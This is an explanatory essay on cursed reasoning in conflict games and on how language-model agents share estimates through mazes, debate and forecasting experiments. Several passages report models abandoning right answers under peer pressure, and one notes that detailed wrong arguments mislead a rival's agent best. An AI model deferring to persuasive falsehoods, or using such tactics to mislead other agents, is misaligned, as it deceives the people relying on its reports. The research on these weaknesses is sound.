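In *Cursed Equilibrium* (2005), the economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin gave a precise form to this mistake, which is the cursed reasoning from the earlier example of rich and poor countries. (The name refers to the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder at an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth.) After a rival acts, a cursed player believes that

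chance of a given strength = α × (its chance before the rival acted) + (1 − α) × (its correct chance given the action).

The number α measures the size of the mistake. A player with α = 0 draws the correct inference from the rival's action, and a player with α = 1 learns nothing from it.

In the compromise game, let strengths run evenly from 0 to 1, and let winning be worth 1, losing 0 and compromise M. Suppose both players retreat below the same cutpoint s. A player exactly at the cutpoint would beat every rival who retreats, so the correct chance of winning is 1. A player who ignored what the retreat implied would put the chance at s. The cursed player's estimate is a weighted average of the two, and at the cutpoint it must equal the value of compromise:

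α × s + (1 − α) × 1 = M, so s = 1 − (1 − M)/α.

If α is at most 1 − M, the formula gives no positive cutpoint and everyone fights. So when M is 0.5, players who give the correct inference at least half of the weight always fight. If α is instead 0.85, players with strengths below about 0.41 retreat.

This formula cannot explain all of the students' choices. Even a player who learned nothing from a retreat would have a cutpoint of M, yet many students retreated with more strength than that. Carrillo and Palfrey therefore add random mistakes, which are more common when they reduce a player's expected payoff by less. The combined model fits the data better than the others they test, with α at about 0.85. It also explains why second movers might fight more readily. A second mover who wrongly retreats always lowers their expected payoff, while a first mover's mistake makes no difference if the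 rival then fights.

One of the rejected models assumes that people think only a limited number of steps ahead. If that were the main cause, the cutpoints should have clustered around three or four values, one for each number of steps, but they were spread smoothly. The betting experiments fit this idea somewhat better. Rogers and colleagues best fit those results with a model in which people make random mistakes and underestimate how well others reason.

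### Cursed players in the dice game

The formula also shows how much error it takes to bring back contests in Fey and Ramsay's dice game, in which a contest requires both players' consent. Let the cost be 0.05 for each player. Suppose both accept with a 5 or 6, and consider a player with a 5. Against an average rival, the contest would be worth +1/2 before the cost. Against a rival who has accepted, it is really worth −1/2. The cursed player accepts if

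α × 1/2 − (1 − α) × 1/2 − 0.05 is at least 0,

which requires α to be at least 0.55. The same calculation for the other numbers gives the following results. Where more than one pattern can persist, the table shows the one with the most contests.

| Size of the mistake (α) | Numbers with which players accept | Share of games with a contest |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.06 | none | 0% |
| 0.06 to 0.55 | 6 | 3% |
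| 0.55 to 0.86 | 5 or 6 | 11% |
| 0.86 or more | 4, 5 or 6 | 25% |

If either player can force a contest, the mistake makes contests less common instead. At α = 0.85, roughly the level in the Princeton experiment, players hold back with a 1, 2 or 3, just as naive players do, so contests take place in 75% of games, compared with at least 97% for perfect reasoners. When contests require both players' consent, the same players have them in 11% of games, compared with none for perfect reasoners.

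The two effects begin at very different levels of error. Under mutual consent, some contests return once α reaches 0.06. When either player can act alone, players hold back with anything higher than a 1 only once α reaches 0.45. An AI agent that reasoned much better than the students, but not perfectly, could therefore still accept a few pointless contests while losing nearly all of the accidental peace.

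People show restraint in the compromise game partly because they fail to see that a hesitant rival is probably weak. Better reasoners would not make that mistake, which should worry anyone who plans to replace human advisers with them in a dispute where either side can strike first and nobody can change the terms. But the losses from war would still restrain them, and they could still agree on different terms if their owners allowed it. The experiment may also understate how much restraint there would be in a real crisis, because its fights don't reduce the players' combined payoff.

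### Why people miss the inference

Cursed equilibrium describes the mistake but does not explain why people make it. They might find it hard to think about another person's private information, or to reason about any event that has not happened yet.

Gary Charness and Dan Levin tried to separate these explanations in 2009 with a game about buying a company. The company is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 1.5 times as much to the buyer. Only the owner knows the value. The buyer makes a single bid, and the owner accepts if the company is worth less to them than the bid.

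If the buyer bids 60, the owner accepts only when the company is worth less than 60 to the owner. Such companies are worth 30 on average to their owners and 45 to the buyer, so the buyer loses an average of 15 when the sale goes through. Any other bid also loses a quarter of its amount on average, so the best bid is zero, but people in these experiments often bid more.

Charness and Levin replaced the owner with a fixed rule that produced the same results. Cursed equilibrium predicts that participants would stop making the mistake, because they no longer had to think about another person's choices, but they made it just as often. At least part of the difficulty therefore lies in working out what an acceptance would imply, even when no other person is involved.

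In a voting experiment published in 2014, Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa found that people had much more trouble learning from a choice they had to imagine than from one they had seen. Alejandro Martínez-Marquina, Muriel Niederle and Emanuel Vespa (2019) returned to the problem of buying a company. In one version, participants bid for a single company that could have either of two values. In the other, they bid for two companies, one of each value, and the same bid applied to both. More people found the best bid in the second version, where the values were certain, even though the arithmetic is essentially the same.

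These results fit the tentative Princeton finding that people respond more strongly to a retreat they have seen. They also suggest a simple aid for human decision-makers. An adviser could list all the kinds of rival the country might face, mark those that would agree to fight, and give the minister the chance of victory against only those, rather than asking for a single judgment about whether to fight. Where war needs both sides' consent, this should make the minister more cautious. Where either side can attack alone, the adviser would instead mark the rivals that would hold back, which could make an attack look more attractive.

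In the earlier arbitration example, it could also help to make one company announce its decision before the other chooses. The second company would then see the first's waiver instead of having to imagine it. The first company would still have the harder task of imagining the other's waiver, but the dispute stays in arbitration if even one company thinks carefully and refuses.

### Testing language models

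Auctions offer some evidence about language models. In a common-value auction, an item is worth the same to every bidder, but each bidder estimates its value separately. In *Learning from Synthetic Labs* (2025), Anand Shah and colleagues ran more than a thousand simulated auctions with GPT-4 models and found that the models suffered from the winner's curse, as people do. They also found that the right advice in the prompt could move the models' bids much closer to the theoretical benchmark.

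Those models are now old, and current ones could easily solve the dice game if someone presented it as a puzzle. It is less clear whether an agent asked only for the odds in a dispute would consider what the rival's choice implied. No published experiment seems to test this in a conflict where each side's strength is private. In Chupilkin's attack-or-wait game, for instance, the agents had no hidden strength, so a rival's restraint could reveal only its intentions.

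A simple test could fill this gap. Two sides, a language model and a rival, each draw a strength from 0 to 100, with all values equally likely. In a war, the stronger side wins a prize worth 1, and fighting subtracts 0.1 from each side's payoff. Peace gives each side 0.5. A side should therefore fight only if its chance of winning, in the cases where its choice matters, is at least 60%. The rival is a program that chooses war when its strength is above 50, and the tester tells the language model this rule.

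The model then faces the same rival under two sets of rules. When either side can start a war, the model's choice matters only if the rival's strength is below 50. A model with a strength of 30 beats 60% of those rivals, so it should fight at 30 or above. When war needs both sides' consent, the choice matters only if the rival's strength is above 50, and the model should fight only at 80 or above. A model that learned nothing from the rival's choice would fight only at 60 or above under both sets of rules.

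| Size of the mistake (α) | Lowest strength at which the model fights if either side can start a war | Lowest strength at which the model fights if both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 73 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 |

The gap between a model's two cutpoints would show how much it learned from the rival's willingness to fight. A model that disliked war would have a higher cutpoint under both rules, so caution alone could not produce the gap. Doubts about the rival's reasoning could not produce it either, because the model is told the program's rule. A tester could then withhold the rule, or replace the program with a copy of the model, to see whether the model expected its rival to reason as well as it did.

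Models have probably read about the published experiments, so the tester should use new numbers and new wording, presenting some cases as lawsuits or border disputes. The model should see the rival's choice before making its own in some trials and have to anticipate that choice in others. If its cutpoints differed between the two kinds of trial, the model would share the weakness that Esponda and Vespa found in people.

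The tester should also vary the model's role, having it decide whether to fight in some trials and advise an official in others. Suppose the official asks only, "What are our chances of winning?" With a strength of 70, the model could truthfully answer 70%, its chance against an average rival. But if war needed both sides' consent, its chance against a rival that agreed to fight would be only 40%. An official who heard only the 70% figure would accept a war worth 0.3 on average instead of a settlement worth 0.5.

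## What language-model agents do when they exchange estimates

Two agents that exchange estimates can come to agree without learning anything from each other. In the example of the two armies, suppose side 1's troops are good and side 2's are poor. Each side, using only its own information, gives side 1 a 0.7 chance of winning, so agents that averaged their estimates would stay at 0.7. Perfect reasoners would work out from the announcements that side 1 had the better troops and move to 0.9.

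An experiment therefore has to measure whether the gap between estimates closes, whether the final estimate reflects what both agents knew, and whether the agents changed their estimates because of evidence or only because of how many agents were on the other side and how confident they were. Nearly all the published experiments use agents that want the same outcome, which makes the exchange easier than it would be between rivals.

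### Mazes with half the map missing

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) built a task that needs both agents' information. They generated six-by-six mazes and gave each agent a copy with about half the cells hidden, so the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents could talk in any way they liked for up to 50 turns, but had to agree on every move. For comparison, a single agent received both copies and solved the maze alone.

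Of the 32 models tested, half had nearly perfect scores when working alone with the full map. Almost all did significantly worse when they had to work with a copy of themselves. Even copies of the same model need to agree on notation. In one failed exchange between two copies of Grok 3, one agent gave positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row.

Speaking order also mattered. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini covered 77% of the distance to the goal on average when o3 spoke first, and 62% when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 spoke second, it tended to copy its partner's loose style instead of first settling how to describe the map. A single opening message from o3 greatly improved the performance of two weaker agents, but the longer they had talked before o3 joined, the less it helped.

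Shi and colleagues used similar mazes to find out what the agents should send each other. They tested pairs of agents running GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 nano or GPT-5.4 mini on 30 mazes, ten times each. For every move, the agents exchanged messages for up to four rounds, and the last speaker's preferred move became the pair's answer. A maze counted as solved only if every move was right.

| Type of message | What an agent sends | Result |
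|---|---|---|
| Action | the move it thinks best | the basis for comparison |
| Stated probabilities | a probability for each possible move | slightly better than actions for GPT-4.1 mini, the same or worse for the other three |
| Sampled probabilities | how often it chooses each move in ten separate answers | better than stated probabilities for GPT-4.1 mini, about the same for GPT-5.4 nano |
| Recalibrated probabilities | its stated probabilities after a correction learned from 100 other mazes | at least twice the success of stated probabilities after four rounds, for all four models |
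| Full response | its reasoning, or whatever else it chooses to pass on | almost no mazes solved by either of the two models tested |

The models' stated probabilities were too unreliable for a partner to use, although in theory they should help by showing how strongly an agent favors a move. The learned correction partly fixed this, but some of its success had little to do with sharing information. Every route ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. A crude rule replaced a model's probabilities with an even split between down and right whenever the model favored up or left. For GPT-5.4 nano, this rule worked about as well as the learned correction. For GPT-5, the learned correction did slightly better than the rule after several rounds.

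The poor result for full responses is more surprising, since honest agents should agree fastest when they share everything. GPT-5.4 nano could find a route when it had the complete map, solving more than 85% of the mazes, but it apparently could not rebuild the missing half of a map from its partner's prose. Some models have trouble combining two halves even when they work alone. About a third of those that Davidson and colleagues tested did significantly worse with two half-maps than with one full map.

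### Overconfidence and anchoring

Shi and colleagues describe two ways in which a stated probability can go wrong with one formula:

stated estimate = 1/2 + c × (honest estimate − 1/2) + λ × (previous speaker's estimate − 1/2).

The number c measures confidence. An agent with c above 1 is overconfident and gives estimates too far from one half, while an agent with c below 1 gives estimates too close to it. The number λ measures anchoring, which is how far the agent leans towards the previous speaker's estimate regardless of its own evidence. An unbiased agent has c = 1 and λ = 0.

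In the earlier forecast built on a chain of three facts, side 1 opens by putting its chance of victory at 0.70. Side 2 knows that the second fact is unfavorable to side 1, so it should reply with 0.55. If side 2 were overconfident but did not anchor (c = 1.4, λ = 0), it would reply with 0.57, which does little harm. If it instead gave its own view half the proper weight and added side 1's view in full (c = 0.5, λ = 1), it would reply with 0.725.

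Side 1 knows that an honest reply would be 0.85 if the second fact were favorable and 0.55 if it were not. Since the reply of 0.725 is closer to 0.85, side 1 concludes that the fact is favorable. It then adds the third fact, which only it knows, and puts its chance of winning at 0.95, when the true chance is 0.45. A reply that was 0.175 too high has made side 1's final estimate 0.50 too high.

Shi and colleagues prove that a correction can undo this kind of bias if it uses both the current and previous statements and has enough past cases to learn from. With these values of c and λ, a favorable fact would have produced a reply of 0.875, so a reply of 0.725 always means that the honest estimate is 0.55. The corrected estimates satisfy conversation calibration. In tests with small networks trained on the mazes, a correction that used only the current statement recovered much of the performance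 lost to overconfidence. When there was also anchoring, the correction that used both statements recovered nearly all of the lost performance.

### Whether more conversation helps

Under an agreement theorem, agents may need many rounds to agree, with each reply building on the last. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models benefit from such exchanges. In its games, two players with a common goal each hold private information, such as a picture, a chess position or a database. Each player can write 128 tokens (words or parts of words) in all, over a conversation of two, four, eight or 16 turns. Extra turns should never hurt, because the players can ignore the replies and send the same message in smaller pieces.

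Extra turns did not improve the results in most of the games, and in some they made them worse. When the players had to answer a question about two pictures, Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning was right 61.5% of the time with two turns and 58.8% with 16. When one player had to identify the picture the other described, the models often stopped too soon. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four turns on average when it could have used 16. Newer Gemini models showed similar trends.

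More turns clearly helped in a game where the players had to find the one person listed in both their databases. But the models mostly guessed one name at a time. With 16 turns, a program that proposed names at random did better than every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning.

The models seem poor at judging what to ask and when they have enough information to stop. Excessive deference does not explain these results, because in the chess game, where the players had to decide whose position came earlier, Gemini models accepted correct proposals far more often than wrong ones. People who played a similar picture game succeeded 86% to 91% of the time and used only about 60 words per picture between them, though they had no word limit. The models' weakness would matter in a dispute, because two agents that stop at the first sign of agreement may settle on terms they would have rejected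 if they had shared the rest of their evidence.

### Debate without new evidence

In multi-agent debate, the most widely studied form of exchange, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and then answer again. The agents usually have no private evidence, so they can learn only how other agents, or other copies of the same model, answered.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a simple majority vote among five agents. The table gives average accuracy over seven sets of questions for two small models that are now old.

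| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote with no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Majority vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Majority vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Their explanation treats an agent's belief as an urn of balls. Suppose an urn contains six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball, and after each round it adds one ball for every answer it hears. If the other agents also give the right answer with probability 0.6 on average, 60% of the added balls will be right on average, so the expected share of right balls stays at 0.6. This makes the share a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. Some debates drift towards the truth and others away from it, but on average debate doesn't make the agents more accurate.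 If five such agents instead answer independently and vote, the majority is right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single agent.

Perfect reasoners in Aaronson's conversations also expect the next estimate to equal the current one on average, yet they get closer to the truth. For example, someone who gives an event a probability of 0.5 and then learns the outcome moves to 1 or 0. These average to 0.5, but the probability given to what really happened rises from 0.5 to 1. In the urn model, the probability of the right answer stays constant too, because each answer adds a vote without revealing new evidence.

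Debate can help if right answers carry more weight than wrong ones. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves this for agents whose stated confidence tends to be higher when they are right, and *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proves it for agents that have learned in training to criticize arguments soundly. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites a theory by Hu and colleagues that gives conditions under which debate beats voting. So the urn model is a good account of copies that count each other's answers, but it does not set a general limit on what agents can learn by talking.

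### Right answers lost and wrong ones corrected

An agent that changes its answer after a debate might have changed it anyway. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, therefore also asked each agent to reconsider alone, without hearing anything about the others. Five copies of GPT-4o answered difficult multiple-choice questions and disagreed on 1,040 of them, which gave 5,200 individual answers. When reconsidering alone, the agents changed 37% of these answers.

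In the remaining cases, the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. But after seeing the others' answers without their reasons, it adopted one of those answers 29% of the time.

- In 1,466 of these cases the agent had started with the right answer, and it switched to a wrong one 20% of the time.
- In 920 cases it had started with a wrong answer and at least one other agent had the right one. It switched to the right answer 38% of the time.

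After adjusting for how many other agents shared the agent's original answer, these rates become about 24% and 33%. So when at least one agent had the right answer, switching helped somewhat more often than it hurt. In about half of the cases where an agent started with a wrong answer, no agent had the right one.

Reading the others' full reasoning made individual agents more accurate but left the majority's accuracy unchanged. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority was right 77.35% of the time both when the agents reconsidered alone and when they read each other's arguments. Reading the arguments corrected 107 questions the majority got wrong when the agents reconsidered alone, but led it to the wrong answer on another 107 it had got right.

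Other studies are less favorable to debate. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), panels of agents running the same model judged whether sources supported a text. When a panel's verdict differed from a single model's, the panel was right in 54%, 50% and 30% of cases on three sets of texts. A mediator who sees two agents converge on a forecast cannot tell from this alone whether the forecast has improved.

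### What persuades a model to give up a right answer

Hao and colleagues also tested which messages lead a model to adopt a wrong answer. They told each model that it had previously given the right answer, then showed it one other agent's wrong answer, presented in four ways. GPT-5.4, a stronger model than GPT-4o, wrote the plausible but wrong arguments. The table gives the share of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer.

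| What the other agent presents | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and general text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and a plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so these rates are much higher than an ordinary debate would produce. The differences between rows are more informative. Confidence alone made a considerable difference to Qwen3-Plus but none to GPT-4o. Text that merely looked like reasoning made GPT-4o more likely to accept the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely. A specific wrong argument misled all three models more often than a bare answer did, although it was also longer. A government that wanted to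 mislead a rival's agent would therefore do better to send a detailed case for its inflated forecast than to send the number alone.

The number of peers who hold an answer also influences an agent. When Hao and colleagues varied how many of an agent's four peers had the right answer, the agent's accuracy was 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Agents that followed the arguments they had rated highly were right more than 90% of the time, while for most models those that did not were right less than 55% of the time. So the models could often recognize a good argument but did not always act on it.

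*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studies agents that exchange no arguments. The agents chose among 48 songs after seeing how many recommendations each song had received from earlier agents. Across eight separate worlds, the songs' popularity varied more than it would have if the agents had chosen independently. This is herding, since early choices that were partly due to chance influenced many later ones.

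Herding matters even in a dispute between two sides, because either side can run any number of copies of its agent. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, so an agent that counted ten matching forecasts from its rival as ten independent opinions would give the rival far too much influence. It should treat all forecasts based on the same model and the same evidence as nearly a single report.

Debating weaker models can also make a stronger model less accurate. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of other models' answers. In 35% to 40% of cases where three copies of one model initially disagreed, the others' wrong reasoning swayed the copy that was right. The same model was right 87.8% of the time alone, but 84.5% after debating two weaker models. A government with the better agent therefore cannot assume that its agent will persuade the other.

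### Exchanged forecasts against averaged ones

Most debates between agents concern questions with known answers. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) instead used 202 questions about future events from a forecasting tournament run by the website Metaculus. Groups of three agents made independent forecasts, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. Each group was either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, or three copies of one of these models. The study scored each group's median forecast by log loss, which penalizes confident errors heavily. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always gave a probability of 0.5 would score 0.693.

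| Group | Background information | Median of independent forecasts | Median after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | divided among them | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three different models | the same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Three copies of one model | divided among them | 0.517 | 0.525 |
| Three copies of one model | the same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 |

The exchange improved the forecasts of mixed groups by about 4% but did not improve those of copies. Only the improvement in the second row is statistically significant (p = 0.017), and it would not remain so after a standard correction for running four tests. The background information did not make independent forecasts significantly more accurate, so the experiment is a poor test of whether agents can pool useful evidence.

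Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) addressed this question more directly in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*. They collected up to 30 documents for each of 375 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Three agents running GPT-5.4 mini all saw the most relevant half of the documents and divided the rest among themselves. A formula then combined their forecasts, giving more weight to those further from 0.5. The table gives the average squared error, where lower is again better and a constant forecast of 0.5 would score 0.25.

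| What the agents did | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Made independent forecasts | 0.206 |
| Exchanged forecasts without reasons | 0.211 |
| Exchanged forecasts and reasons once | 0.178 |
| Exchanged forecasts and reasons twice | 0.196 |
| Exchanged forecasts and reasons once, with all documents shared | 0.193 |

In this test, exchanging only numbers was no better than combining independent forecasts, while exchanging reasons helped. Some of the smaller differences may be chance. Three repetitions of the main test gave an average error of 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009, so the 0.178 in the table was lucky. With the same method, the error fell from 0.184 to 0.163 for DeepSeek-V3.2, but only from 0.209 to 0.204 for the weaker Llama 4 Scout.

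Agents who exchange only numbers can sometimes gain information about the outcome, as the example of the two armies shows. Li and colleagues argue from information theory that they never can, but their argument follows one agent's estimate from round to round and leaves out the estimates that agent receives from the others. A better explanation is that the agents did not know what kind of document each number was based on. Aumann's coin-tossers have the same difficulty when neither knows how many tosses the other has seen.

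A forecaster can usually put the important point of a news article into a sentence, but half a map is useless if a few cells are wrong. The benefit of sharing reasons is therefore consistent with the mazes, where full responses led to almost complete failure. Evidence about a war includes both kinds of information. "Two of the five brigades have no fuel" would probably be passed on accurately, but the positions of those brigades along a front would be better sent as data.

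The exchange also reduced the variance between the agents' forecasts by 73% to 92%, depending on how Li and colleagues had divided the documents. A reduction of that size would shrink a gap of 0.3 between two forecasts to between 0.08 and 0.16, which is small enough for a settlement if war costs the two sides a total of 0.2. Li and colleagues see the remaining disagreement as useful protection against herding, though among perfect reasoners with a common prior it would be a sign that they had stopped exchanging estimates too early.

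Simple averaging is not a strong alternative when models make the same mistakes. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the average of four models' forecasts had a squared error of 0.219 and their median 0.215, while the best single model scored 0.217. A prediction market's price did much better, at 0.176. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), notes that adding a weaker forecaster with different errors can improve an average more than adding a stronger one that makes the same errors as the forecasters already included.

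Another option is to have another agent examine the disagreements. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that such a supervisor substantially improved on the simple average of independent forecasts. But in Li and colleagues' test, where no method could look for new documents, their version of this system had an error of 0.247, compared with 0.201 for a single agent with a plain prompt.

### Forecasts of real conflicts

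The Metaculus questions included some on geopolitics, but Schneider and Schramm don't report those results separately. Research on conflict forecasts has mostly tested models one at a time, and its results suggest problems that an exchange of estimates would have to overcome.

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested whether two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, could predict conflict escalation. When given no evidence, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries with little news coverage, including Yemen and South Sudan, but only 53 escalated. GPT-4o predicted none of the 11 escalations in Ethiopia, while Llama predicted nine.

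Two agents running Llama would have agreed immediately about Yemen and usually been wrong. An agent running Llama and one running GPT-4o would often have disagreed about Ethiopia even though neither had private evidence to share, as if they had different priors. Both problems exist before the agents exchange estimates, and only outside evidence can solve them.

Models may also make poor use of such evidence. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites an earlier test, EvolveCast, in which models changed their forecasts too little and inconsistently in response to new information. Yet the models in the debate experiments often gave up right answers after seeing only another agent's opinion. These were different tasks, and no study seems to have compared the two tendencies in one model. A conflict forecaster with both would give too little weight to reports from the front and too much to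 the other side's claims.

### From partners to rivals

Failure in a cooperative task is stronger evidence about rivals than success is. If two agents cannot combine their halves of a map when both want to reach the goal, they will not find it easier when they have a reason to deceive each other. But agents that can combine them might not do so in a dispute, where each side may gain from the other's mistakes.

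Recalibration, for example, works only if different honest estimates lead to different statements. In the earlier bargaining example, a weak side and a strong side both announce a 0.75 chance of victory, so no correction could recover the honest estimate from that number. A rival that knew the other side's correction could also change how much it exaggerated, which a partner in the maze would have no reason to do.

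An agent that readily adopts a partner's view will sometimes correct its own errors, but a rival could exploit the same habit. An owner might respond by telling the agent to rely on its own judgment. Hao and colleagues gave an instruction of this kind to the agents most likely to switch. It reduced harmful switches by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by about 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. Similarly, an agent told to resist a rival's bluffs would probably also ignore some of the rival's genuine evidence.

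A direct test could use the materials from *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), which give an agent 31 historical cases, 76 expert assessments and 736 simulation runs about a possible invasion. The same data come in three versions, naming the two sides China and Taiwan, Turkey and Cyprus, or State A and State B. An experimenter could divide the data between two agents and let them exchange forecasts and reasons. Some pairs would earn points for the accuracy of their final forecasts, and others would bargain over a prize and fight a costly war if they failed to agree.

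The experimenter would have all the data and could compare the agents' final forecasts with a forecast based on the whole file and with the average of their first estimates. The version that leaves the countries unnamed would show how well the agents combine evidence when they have few existing opinions about those countries. The difference in results between pairs that have something to gain from misleading each other and pairs that don't would measure how much information is lost because of that incentive.
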